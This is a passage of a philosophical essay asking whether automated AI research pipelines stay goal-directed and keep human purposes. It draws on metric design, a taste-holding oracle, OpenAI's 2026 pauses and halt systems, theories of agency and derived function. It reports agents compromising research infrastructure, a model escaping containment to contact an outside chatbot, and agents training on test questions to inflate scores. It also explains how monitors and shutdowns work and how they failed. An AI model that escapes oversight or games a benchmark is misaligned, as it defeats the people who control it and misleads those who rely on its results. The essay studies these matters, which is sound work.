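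$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the guesser's score drops to 40 and the candid model's stays at 60. The penalty, *c*, also determines how sure a model should be before it answers, which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 1 and 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the right penalty for questions about drug doses differs from the right one for a pub quiz.

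Ratti calls this kind of decision value specification, and one of his examples shows how much can depend on it. The F-measure combines two quantities, precision *P* and recall *R*, with a weight β for their relative importance:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

Applied to uncertainty, precision is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the model hedged. Suppose two models each get 40 answers wrong on a test. The first hedges 80 answers, including 36 of its wrong ones. The second hedges 20, including 16 of its wrong ones.

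| Model | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cautious | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The winner depends on β. If an agent uses a software library's default β, that choice determines how often the product will warn its users.

Choosing β well does not solve the snow problem. If most of the hard questions in the test are medical, a model can score well by hedging whenever a question contains a medical word. To detect this, the team would have to add easy medical questions and hard questions about other subjects. The score also does not measure whether users understand the warning.

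A rubric can include more of the original reason, for example by asking whether the answer tells the reader what to check. But a judge has to interpret every criterion, so a longer rubric brings back the difficulty the specification had.

### One researcher's judgement, stored for agents

People who write metrics and specifications have to anticipate the cases that matter, whereas a person who is present can respond to a case nobody foresaw. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to store that ability in the system they describe in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They argue that an agent can't learn from the metric it optimises which research direction is worth pursuing. Their earlier system, built like autoresearch, kept refining its best configuration, so they added an oracle called kkanbu, which holds one researcher's taste and is the only part of the new system allowed to make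 subjective judgements.

The oracle's profile is a network of 54 linked statements, each with a reason and a confidence score. The researcher dictated 12 of them. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for gaps in the profile and asked about them, and the researcher approved or edited every answer. One statement reads in part, "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

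Agents consult the oracle when they choose what to search for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and what to pursue next. The program finds the statements relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer in the researcher's voice. Zhang and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI, by contrast, puts preferences into a model's weights during training. Other agents can question the oracle during the work, and people can read the profile.

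The team tested the system on a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way between obstacles. It ran the same eleven lines of research with the oracle (45 experiments) and without it (34 experiments). In both versions, the system had to write down each prediction, and the result that would refute it, before training began, and couldn't change either afterwards.

The oracle didn't improve the trained models' scores. The best trained model in the version without the oracle scored 90.96 out of 100, while the best in the version with it scored between 87.3 and 88.5. In the version without the oracle, two failed experiments led the agents to notice that the expert program they were imitating never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. They gave the expert that ability and trained a new model on its behaviour. The version with the oracle produced the highest score overall,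 92.43, using a filter that changes the robot's commands when it is on course for a collision. The filter needed no training, and the team chose its setting on the same tests that produced the score.

The two versions differed more in what they investigated. The researcher's profile lists four places to seek improvement, including changes made after training, such as the filter. The version with the oracle explored all four, while the other never tried changes after training. Its lines of research also didn't share findings, and seven of them separately identified the fault in the expert before one acted on it.

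This looks like a human preference surviving in the choice of experiments, which comparing scores wouldn't have revealed. But the evidence is weaker than the design suggests. A different researcher ran each version, so the difference could come from the researchers. The instructions for both versions already contained much of the same taste. According to the main text, the version without the oracle consulted no record of taste, but an appendix mentions a digest of the profile for that version. Neither version drifted towards polishing its best score, and the fixed predictions seem to have prevented that even without the oracle.

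In the uncertainty example, an agent might find that users rate hedged answers lower, and ask whether it may drop the hedges in casual conversation. A metric based on ratings would favour dropping them. An oracle given the developer's reason for hedging, which is that people act on what they read, could answer that even a casual question about mixing medicines needs a hedged answer. This comes closer to tracking than a fixed score can.

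The aim gets lost when the profile contains nothing relevant and the oracle answers anyway. It marked nine of its answers as low confidence. In four, it refused to decide, but in the other five it gave the agents what they asked for, with a warning. It also doesn't check whether agents followed its advice or whether it gave two of them opposite advice. The records let a person trace a decision back to the statements behind it, but they don't include the interviews that produced those statements.

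### The power to stop

People who no longer follow the details of the work can still stop it, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, around the time of their attack on Hugging Face. It shut down the service in which training runs execute code, then restored it with restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment.

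Some of the halted work moved elsewhere. On 7 August, early signs that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions on it. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but OpenAI reports that an increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The stop kept a risky model out of insecure environments, as intended, but had little effect on the total amount of training.

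The August rules also cover how staff should stop a run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

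In September the system partly failed. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown didn't work, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to replace the model involved with a fresh run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months.

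On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described new safeguards, including a central halt system. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When a stop depends on a person, that person now accounts for most of the delay. If staff use the full 30 minutes that the August rules allow them, the 35 seconds add about 2 per cent to that time.

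The September failure shows why a team should assume it can stop a run only if it has tested that ability. It also illustrates the tracing condition, since a person understood the alert well enough to end the run after the automatic system had failed. Responsibility higher up is fairly clear on paper. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for releasing advanced models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

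The power to stop a run does much less to preserve the developers' intention when that intention concerns a disposition, such as admitting uncertainty. The August monitors look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that is slowly becoming overconfident does none of these things. The developers could test candour at every checkpoint and halt the run if the result fell below a limit, but the stop would then be only as good as the test. Stopping a run also only prevents an unwanted result, so the team still needs another way to get the model it wanted.

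### When approval becomes a formality

Each of these methods leaves people with something to approve, whether a rubric, an oracle's profile, a change to the rewards or a finished model. Critics can object that such approval is empty if people can't read what they approve. An agent may change thousands of lines of code in a night. The reviewer can then refuse the changes but has no basis for deciding whether to, so approval becomes mechanical.

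Whether this has happened in a given team is something the team can measure. Suppose that 5 per cent of an agent's proposed changes would make the model less candid, and that a reviewer approves 99 per cent of the harmless changes and 95 per cent of the harmful ones. The share of harmful changes among those approved is

$$\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.99}\approx 0.048$$

The review has lowered the share from 5 to 4.8 per cent. A team could estimate the reviewer's figures by planting changes it knows to be harmful and counting how many get through.

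Defenders of automation reply that people don't need to read everything, because a few well-placed decisions may be enough. If the reviewer in the example stops reading code and looks at one hidden test of candour, which catches 80 per cent of the harmful changes and passes 99 per cent of the harmless ones, the share falls to about 1 per cent with far less work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support this view, since they accept control from a distance and require only one person with the right understanding. Ratti's tumour classes also support it, because scientists can check them without being able to read the model.

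The reply holds when people know which behaviour they care about and can test it independently of the agent. It doesn't help with a trait nobody has thought of, which a person who reads the changes or talks to the model might notice. The agent's reports also have to be readable enough for that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots must check in advance whether their systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that aircraft designers must not make this check unduly difficult. Developers of a research agent have a similar duty to the people who will approve its work.

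When people make only a few decisions, it also matters more whether the same person understands both ends of the process. In the uncertainty example, one employee may write the line in the specification, an agent may choose the penalty for wrong answers, and a manager may approve the model because its score went up. The employee knows why users need to be told when the model is uncertain but has never seen the penalty, and the manager doesn't know that a different penalty would have led to a different model. To meet the tracing condition, at least one of them would have to follow the aim from the specification to the penalty and then test the finished model with questions it can't answer.

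## Whether the system stays goal-directed without people

Even if no employee follows an aim from the specification through to the finished model, the pipeline may still be pursuing a goal. To find out, we need a test that distinguishes goal-directed systems from those that merely have regular effects. The test must apply to the developers and training pipeline together, as well as to a single person or machine. One definition of goal-directedness is based on what a system does after a disturbance, and another on what it would do if its actions had different effects.

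### Returning to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The wide range is its basin of attraction. The simplest example in the essay is a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² = 2. With a step size *s*, each update is

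$$x \leftarrow x - s\cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

If *s* is 0.1 and the first guess is 1, the second guess is 1.4. If someone overwrites 1.4 with 1.2, the next update gives 1.47, and later guesses still settle at 1.414. But −1 is outside the basin, so overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −1.414 instead.

The same definition covers a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. Flint treats the people, the materials and the site as one physical system, without asking which part does the optimising. Billiard balls in motion do not meet the definition, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

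This definition is broad. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, although only weakly, since a small barrier would stop it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects to accounts of this type because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show stable or recurrent behaviour. Flint's answer is that optimisation comes in degrees. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust, because it can then recover from more kinds of disturbance. A reviewer of the essay thought this still left out learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

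### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

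Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves in the direction it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

If *q* drops to 0.1, that chance falls to 0.30, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

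The same method can identify the mouse's goal. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. A variable is a goal in this technical sense if the system keeps adapting to it even when the variable no longer affects anything else.

Kenton and colleagues then consider a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Most models trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because the policy doesn't adapt to such a change once the weights are frozen, but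 training with the change in place would have produced a different policy.

A room with a thermostat and a working heater meets Flint's definition, since it returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. Other recent accounts are stricter. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a "delegated system" because it compares the temperature with the setpoint but never assesses whether the difference matters. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls it reactive, with no model of its own and the physics of temperature built into its design.

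An automated pipeline isn't shown to be goal-directed by itself if it passes the test only because its developers would have built it differently. As with the thermostat, people are then part of the system that passes. Autoresearch, Karpathy's small research agent project, can pass alone if high learning rates start to hurt performance, because its agent will see worse scores and try lower rates. If the file that computes the score breaks, the project passes only together with a person, because the rules forbid the agent to edit that file.

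### An argument for a wholly artificial composite

The definitions suggest a short argument:

1. The composite of developers and pipeline is goal-directed.
2. It is goal-directed because its parts carry out certain functions, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine carries out each one.
3. Machines can carry out each of these functions.
4. A composite in which machines carry out all of them would therefore be goal-directed and wholly artificial.

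The first premise probably holds for a small team. When the SmolLM3 team found that its model was doing worse than the previous one, it traced the bug and restarted the run, much as the building crew replaces the wall. The team would also have chosen another learning rate if 0.0002 had made training unstable, which satisfies Kenton and colleagues' definition.

A large company is less obviously one system, because its departments want different things. An example from reinforcement learning suggests that the company can still have a goal that none of its departments has. In an actor-critic program, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues show that a detailed model of such a program contains two agents, one aiming at accurate predictions and the other at high predictions from the critic. A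 coarser model, which they also consider accurate, has a single agent that aims at reward.

OpenAI's use of computing power in August 2026 may be an example. Restrictions on its Astra model cut the processors for that class of model by 59.2 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the difference. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the other models' allocation rose by 17.2 per cent, so they must already have been using almost three times as much as Astra. If Astra started with 100 units, it lost 59 while the others went from about 293 to 343, so the total fell by about 2 per cent.

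Working around an obstacle, as the system seems to do here, doesn't show that it has a goal, since a river also flows around a rock. Processors are expensive, and almost any company would find a use for idle ones. To apply Kenton and colleagues' test, we would have to know whether staff would have left the processors idle if experiments on other models had been useless. OpenAI reports anecdotally that researchers found other uses for compute they could no longer spend on the restricted work. That supports the first premise, but it doesn't show whether the aim was to improve models or just to keep the processors busy. The new rules covered only Astra, so moving to other models didn't evade them. People also made many of the choices, so the case is not evidence that machines could make them.

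Both definitions support the second premise, since neither depends on what the parts are made of. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, the capacity to carry things out, awareness of the situation and planning. Different parties can supply these, as they already do when a company hires management consultants. If a program replaced the consultants and its advice depended on the circumstances in the same way as theirs, the company would be just as goal-directed.

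But "in the same way" is a hard condition to meet. An analyst whose job is to compare training runs may also object to the product, notice fraud or resign in protest. The job description doesn't include these things, so a program built from it probably won't do them. The second premise is true only if the list of functions includes everything relevant that the people do.

The third premise has a gap of its own. A machine may be able to take over any one function while people do the rest, because they correct its mistakes, but it doesn't follow that machines can take over all of them at once. Suppose a loop has five automated functions, and in each cycle each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a way that only a person would repair. The chance of getting through 100 cycles without such a failure is

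$$0.99^{5\times100}\approx0.007$$

A fully automated composite therefore also needs machines that can make the repairs. AutoRL's agents brought a training run through 11 failures in two weeks, which is some evidence that machines can repair technical faults. It is harder to automate fixing a metric that has no technical fault but no longer measures what people want.

### When the answers leak

The strongest objection to the argument is that people revise the goal they are pursuing when the metric stops serving its purpose. A system without people may just keep pursuing the metric.

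Suppose a company wants a model that gives customers correct answers to technical questions. It compares training runs on a benchmark of 100 questions, but somebody has posted the answers to 40 of them online. The model from run A, trained without the leaked page, can answer 66 per cent of such questions. The model from run B, trained with the page, has memorised the 40 answers but can answer only 60 per cent of other questions, so it scores 40 + 36 = 76 on the benchmark.

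| Test | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark with 40 leaked answers | 66 | 76 |
| 100 new questions | 66 | 60 |

A loop that keeps the highest scorer will keep B. If a research agent runs the loop, it may work out that pages of this kind raise the score and collect more of them, even though nobody told it to cheat. Agents in PostTrainBench went further and trained directly on test questions. The score can keep rising while the model gets no better at answering customers. People who read the complaints, or who try the model on a problem of their own, can notice this, write new questions and keep A.

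Leaks like this affect published results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent when researchers faithfully recreated a benchmark with new items. The survey calls methods for detecting memorised test items noisy and contested. It reports that work on contamination-resistant tests favours continually making new tests from material newer than the models' training data.

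Both systems in the example adapt, so both are goal-directed on Kenton and colleagues' definition. We can identify their goals with the test that separated the mouse's position from the cheese. Before the leak, choosing the run with the higher score usually gave customers a more useful model. After the leak, it no longer does. The automated loop still adapts to whatever raises the score, so the score is its goal. The people stop pursuing the score once it no longer leads to better answers, so the composite that includes them was using the score only as a means to those answers.

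The objection therefore shows that removing people from a composite may change its goal, but it doesn't refute the conclusion that the composite can be goal-directed without them. Nobody could have detected this change from the composite's choices before the leak, because it would have kept the same runs with or without people.

The people in this example are unusually conscientious. If a company's investors follow the benchmark rankings, its managers might learn about the leak and say nothing. The score would then be a goal for the composite even with people in it. Whether the score is a goal depends on whether someone would give it up in response to the leak, and having people on the staff doesn't guarantee that.

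### Machines that replace their own metric

A defender of the argument can reply that noticing a leak and changing the benchmark is one more function, so a machine might do it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this at Meta. Their research agent builds a benchmark for other research agents and revises it over ten rounds. In each round, several models attempt the tasks, and a language model judge checks whether the tasks are valid, correct, feasible and useful. The judge is needed because an agent that optimized only for low scores could make the tasks impossible.

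In one draft, the judge found that supposedly neutral files gave away the answers. One file contained a note explicitly listing which requested items a table had left out. The judge connected this with the solvers' near-perfect scores and explained why the benchmark no longer measured what it was supposed to. The program stored the criticism where the research agent could use it in the next round, without a person having to notice the leak.

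Designing a good benchmark without people was harder. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent built entirely by itself, which left almost no room to distinguish strong models. When a person described in one sentence what to test, which was whether a reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1. With detailed directions and source documents, it scored 65.9. On a second subject, avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it scored 90.7 with the one-sentence description and 84.4 with the detailed directions. The comparison with 98.0 is rough because Li and colleagues made only one run without people, and the agent chose its own subject for that run. They also expect the results to change as models improve.

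Other systems go further and let agents rewrite the metric from a charter, a statement in words of what people want. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, describe one called SAGA. A scientist might ask it for an antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to synthesise. SAGA then repeats four steps:

1. A planner proposes measurable objectives.
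2. An implementer writes programs that score candidate molecules on those objectives.
3. An optimiser searches for molecules with high scores.
4. An analyser examines the results and reports problems to the planner.

When the researchers ran only the optimiser, with fixed objectives, it increased predicted antibacterial activity but produced molecules that were much less drug-like. In the fully automated mode, the analyser found that drug-likeness was falling as activity rose, and that many of the best-scoring molecules contained groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and the later molecules did better on both. The researchers synthesised 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four of them, combined with a compound that makes bacteria more permeable, inhibited *E. coli* growth by more than 80 per cent, and one of the four showed little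 toxicity to human cells at an effective dose.

This is a good answer to the objection as it stands, because a machine changed the metric when the metric stopped serving its purpose. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a similar system, with an "Objective Agent" instructed to write a function that estimates the research goal better than the existing ones. If the company with the leaked benchmark used such agents and they detected the leak, its automated loop could also abandon the old score.

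The remaining difficulty is that something has to determine which metrics are better. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes systems of this kind with two functions. In the notation below, λ is the current metric, Ψ is a candidate's score under that metric, and Φ is an external evaluation of the result, for instance by experiment or against a broader goal:

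$$\max_{\lambda}\ \Phi(\lambda,x^{*}(\lambda)),\qquad x^{*}(\lambda)=\arg\max_x \Psi(x,\lambda)$$

In the leaked-benchmark example, Ψ is the score on the benchmark and Φ is how often customers get correct answers. A system that adjusts λ to increase Φ has Φ as its goal. But if customers start asking for instructions that would help them hurt someone, correct answers are no longer what people want, and a system that only maximises Φ will keep giving them. Developers could add another function to revise Φ, but it would have the same problem.

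People may not have a fixed top-level objective. They sometimes give up an aim because an argument persuades them or because they see what achieving it involves. Research agents built on language models may be similar, since a model has to interpret its charter and may interpret it differently the next time. SAGA is currently more limited. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it needs objectives a computer can check, and that its high-level goals often specify in advance what kind of thing it may design.

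However, being able to give up an aim is not the same as being goal-directed. On Flint's definition, a composite that changes its final target whenever its staff change their minds is, if anything, less of an optimising system, because it doesn't keep returning to the same place. Its advantage is that people can redirect it. The bigger worry about losing the people is therefore that the composite will keep pursuing an aim it should have given up, rather than that it will stop pursuing anything.

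### A closed company, a passive approver and a company of machines

Suppose a company fails with its cloud bill paid until the end of the month, and its research agents keep training models. Nobody will use these models, but neither definition requires that anyone benefit from reaching the target. The loop still recovers from crashes and changes its methods when they stop working, so it remains goal-directed until the money runs out. For cases like this, Flint suggests either assuming an external power supply or asking whether a system tends towards its target up to a stated time. A loop that could earn money to pay the bill would be more robust, because it could also recover from a loss of funding.

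The loop is still adapting, which matters to whether it counts as an agent. If the company left behind only a finished model with frozen weights, Kenton and colleagues' remark about trained policies might apply, and the model might not count as an agent by itself. A research agent's weights may also be frozen, but it can read a new result and change its plan, so it adapts to at least some changes.

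In the second case, the company is still open and a person has to approve every step, but she always says yes. Du and colleagues describe a "co-pilot" mode in which scientists accept or revise SAGA's proposals in every round. If a scientist would accept any proposal, this mode behaves just like the fully automated one. The composite includes a person, but only its artificial parts affect its goal. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which agents discover algorithms and human guidance of the outer loop is optional from the start, so the system can run without even this approval.

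The approver may still be necessary, because the system might wait forever if she went on holiday. Flint discusses a similar question about the liver of a person who is trying to make money. The person would fail without a liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is trying to make money. Likewise, the work could depend on the approver to continue even if she has no influence on its aims.

A record of a thousand approvals can't establish that this is her situation, because the proposals may all have been good and she may be ready to refuse a bad one. In that case the composite would behave differently with her than without her. The definition depends on what she would do with a bad proposal, which planting some would reveal.

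The third case, legal or not, is a company in which AI systems fill every post, from research to management. Kenton and colleagues' first example of an agent was a firm setting its prices, and they didn't need to mention its employees. Such a company passes the same test if it would lower its prices when customers became more sensitive to them, or find another supplier when one went bankrupt. It would still depend on people as customers, but that doesn't make them part of the company, just as cheese isn't part of the mouse that depends on it.

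Such a company might be one agent or many. When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' method assigns the decisions of both to a single agent, which the researchers consider a mistake and hope to correct. The number of agents matters little to the argument about composites, because many artificial agents with one goal would still be a wholly artificial system pursuing that goal. Whether the company has human owners matters more.

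### Ownership, budget and the power to halt

Human owners might count as part of the system even if they never come to work. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no neutral way to settle such questions. To decide whether something is an agent, we first have to choose its boundary, a way to identify the source of its actions, and standards for what counts as having a goal and as adapting. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity.

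The choice of what to include in the model can change the result. Kenton and colleagues point out that if we leave out a decision, the things it directly affects will look like decisions, and if we leave out the real goal, the things that lead directly to it will look like goals. Suppose an owner increases the computing budget whenever the models improve. If we leave her out of the analysis, the budget will seem to adjust itself in pursuit of better models. If we leave out customers, we will conclude that the company's goal is its benchmark score, even if its staff would drop the score as soon as it stopped helping customers.

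Some boundaries are still better than others. For each supposed part, we can ask whether it would respond to what the system does and whether that response would change the system's direction.

A budget paid in advance would not change with the quality of the models, so it is more like fuel, or the power supply in the builders' chamber. The owner who pays more when the models improve steers the company through its budget, because her preferences partly determine which models it makes.

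Owning shares in the company does not by itself affect its goal. An heir who doesn't know about her shares does nothing to direct the company, though she may have the power to. If she learns about them and replaces the charter, she becomes part of what determines the company's goal.

The power to halt falls somewhere between these. An owner who can only shut the system down, and would do so only in an emergency, limits how long it runs but doesn't give it another aim. An owner who stops a run because the benchmark has leaked, changes the benchmark and starts again is doing what the people did in the example. OpenAI says its people still decide on direction and deployment. If they would change those decisions when the results gave them reason to, the company's composite is not wholly artificial, even if agents do nearly all the work between decisions.

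Some government could always cut off the company's electricity, or seize the company and change its charter. Critics could object that this makes a wholly artificial composite impossible, but a remote possibility of intervention is little help in predicting how the system will behave. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, and for most predictions about a company of machines we could leave the government out. We would have to include it if officials were reading the company's results every week and changing its orders.

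## Whether a goal set once by people remains theirs

Suppose the founders of an automated company write its charter, start its research agents and never look at the results again. Everything the company does still goes back to them, so one could argue that its purposes remain human:

1. People set the first goal.
2. The agents make every later choice in order to serve that goal.
3. A thing that exists to serve a person's goal has that person's purpose.
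4. The purposes of the pipeline and its models therefore stay human, however many models come in between.

*Artefacts*, a page from an online text on AI and philosophy, describes an older version of this argument from derivation. On this version, machines can't have goals of their own, because everything they do is ultimately the result of people having made them for human ends. If that is right, a company whose parts are all artificial could still have entirely human aims.

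### The vending machine in Panama

The argument relies on a distinction, which the philosopher John Searle made famous, between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Intentionality here means being about something, and has little to do with intending. A thought can be about rain in its own right, while the word "rain" on a page is about rain only because people use it that way. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, explains that on this view a computer is like the page, because any meaning in it comes from the programmer. We can divide purposes in the same way. A derived purpose is one that a thing has only because its maker or user gave it.

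Dennett's 1987 essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" shows that it matters whether a device's purpose comes from its maker or its user. A detector in an American vending machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into the same state, that is an error. Suppose somebody then installs the detector in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as the American quarter. The detector works as before, but its job is now to accept balboas, and American quarters count as slugs.

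A derived purpose needn't remain the original designer's. One company might train a scoring model to detect flattery and remove it, and another might use the same model to find the most flattering answers. A defender of the argument can reply that such a change requires a new human user, and that research agents don't count as users because their purposes are derived too. The dispute then depends on whether an artefact can have purposes that aren't just its maker's.

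### The sleeper and her robot

Dennett answers with a thought experiment from the same essay, retold in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A woman wants to see the year 2401, and can only do so by hibernating in a capsule that needs power and protection for four centuries. She can't count on her descendants to look after it, and a fixed installation couldn't move if a freeway were planned there. So she puts the capsule inside a giant robot, which has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans as conditions change. Other sleepers' robots compete for the same resources, and hers must decide quickly which of them to cooperate with.

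All the robot's later preferences descend from the ones she gave it, but it may spend a century on an ill-advised project, or another robot may persuade it to put some other mission before hers. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived purposes must say that the robot's purposes still come entirely from her, however far it strays. Dennett calls this position "client centrism" and thinks that anyone who accepts it must also say that human purposes are only derived, because natural selection shaped human bodies as survival machines for genes. He prefers to conclude that our purposes are derived but still real and our own, and that a sufficiently capable robot's could be too. A couple who decide not to have children, for example, are acting on their own purpose, although their capacity to have purposes comes from a process that favoured reproduction.

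Many philosophers dismissed this as too radical. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, replied that the biology was uncontested, since bodies are products of a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes. Nanay still finds a problem in the biology. A programmer's design explains why a program has its features, but philosophers dispute whether selection explains why an organism has its traits. Elliott Sober argues that selection only eliminates. If one of two siblings inherits a useful mutation and the other dies without it, the mutation and inheritance explain the survivor's trait, but the sibling's death does not. Karen Neander answers that selection can help to explain traits when changes accumulate over generations.

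The same dispute applies to training. If a team trains 100 models with different seeds and keeps the most candid, the team's choice explains why it released a candid model, but the seed explains why that model is candid. Population-based training is closer to the kind of selection Neander has in mind, because its changes accumulate.

But Dennett's main point doesn't need evolution. Parents may bring up a daughter to want to be a doctor, and medicine can still become her own purpose. So the third step of the argument from derivation is false as a general rule. The comparison with genes is less helpful in showing when a purpose no longer belongs to those who set it, because genes can't literally want anything and nobody wrongs them by remaining childless. A company's founders do want something and can object if they don't get it.

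### A tutor that another model trained

Suppose a developer asks a research agent to build a tutor model that helps pupils understand mathematics. The agent chooses the data and settings, and rewards the model according to how highly pupils rate their lessons. The finished tutor mostly gives pupils the answers to their homework, because pupils like that. Is its purpose still to help them understand mathematics, as the developer asked?

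Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) offers a way to answer. On her account, roughly, a thing can have a function because it is a copy of earlier things and exists because they did a certain job, as hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. It can also have a function because it was made by a device that normally does its own job by making such things. Millikan calls this second kind a derived proper function. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* argues that derived functions help explain how traits that first appear during one organism's life can have functions. This argument is useful here because there may never have been a tutor like this one.

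The agent's job was to produce a model that helps pupils understand, so the tutor has that function even though it doesn't perform it. Millikan compares such cases to a can opener that can't open cans, which is still a can opener, though a bad one. This is the best support for the argument from derivation, since a human purpose can pass through a machine to its products and remain the standard for judging whether they fail.

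Another of Millikan's examples, in *Biofunctions*, weakens the case for inheritance. A baby sea otter learns to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state whose function is to make it eat sea urchins. Such functions can produce further ones "to any degree of nesting". A developer could likewise tell each new model to pursue whatever goal the previous model passed on, rather than a fixed goal such as helping pupils understand mathematics. A model that then inherited a corrupted goal and pursued it would be functioning properly.

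The tutor's habit of giving answers survived during training because it earned high ratings. Millikan includes learned behaviour among the things that can have functions, so on her theory the habit may have the function of earning ratings even though the tutor as a whole has the function of teaching.

### Reasons that a system learns

Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, but the hardware and the program are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, a pupil's question triggers the tutor's reply, but the reward, data and settings structured the tutor to reply as it does. The agent chose them, and the developer's instructions structured that choice. The developer is therefore part of the causal history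 of every answer, though this doesn't establish for what purpose the tutor gives them.

Dretske thinks learning can give a system reasons of its own. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. The fact that the state indicates red pellets helps explain why the bird pecks.

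Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or an engineer could set up the same connection. One reply is that a thermostat would otherwise count as an agent. Butlin grants the requirement of learning for the sake of argument but finds it too weak, because AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also satisfies Dretske's conditions and pursues no goal. Its outputs have no effect on the images it sees next. Butlin adds that the learning itself must be sensitive to what outputs lead to, as it is in reinforcement learning. One common method, Q-learning, changes its estimate *Q(s, a)* of the value of taking action *a* in state *s* in the direction of

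$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

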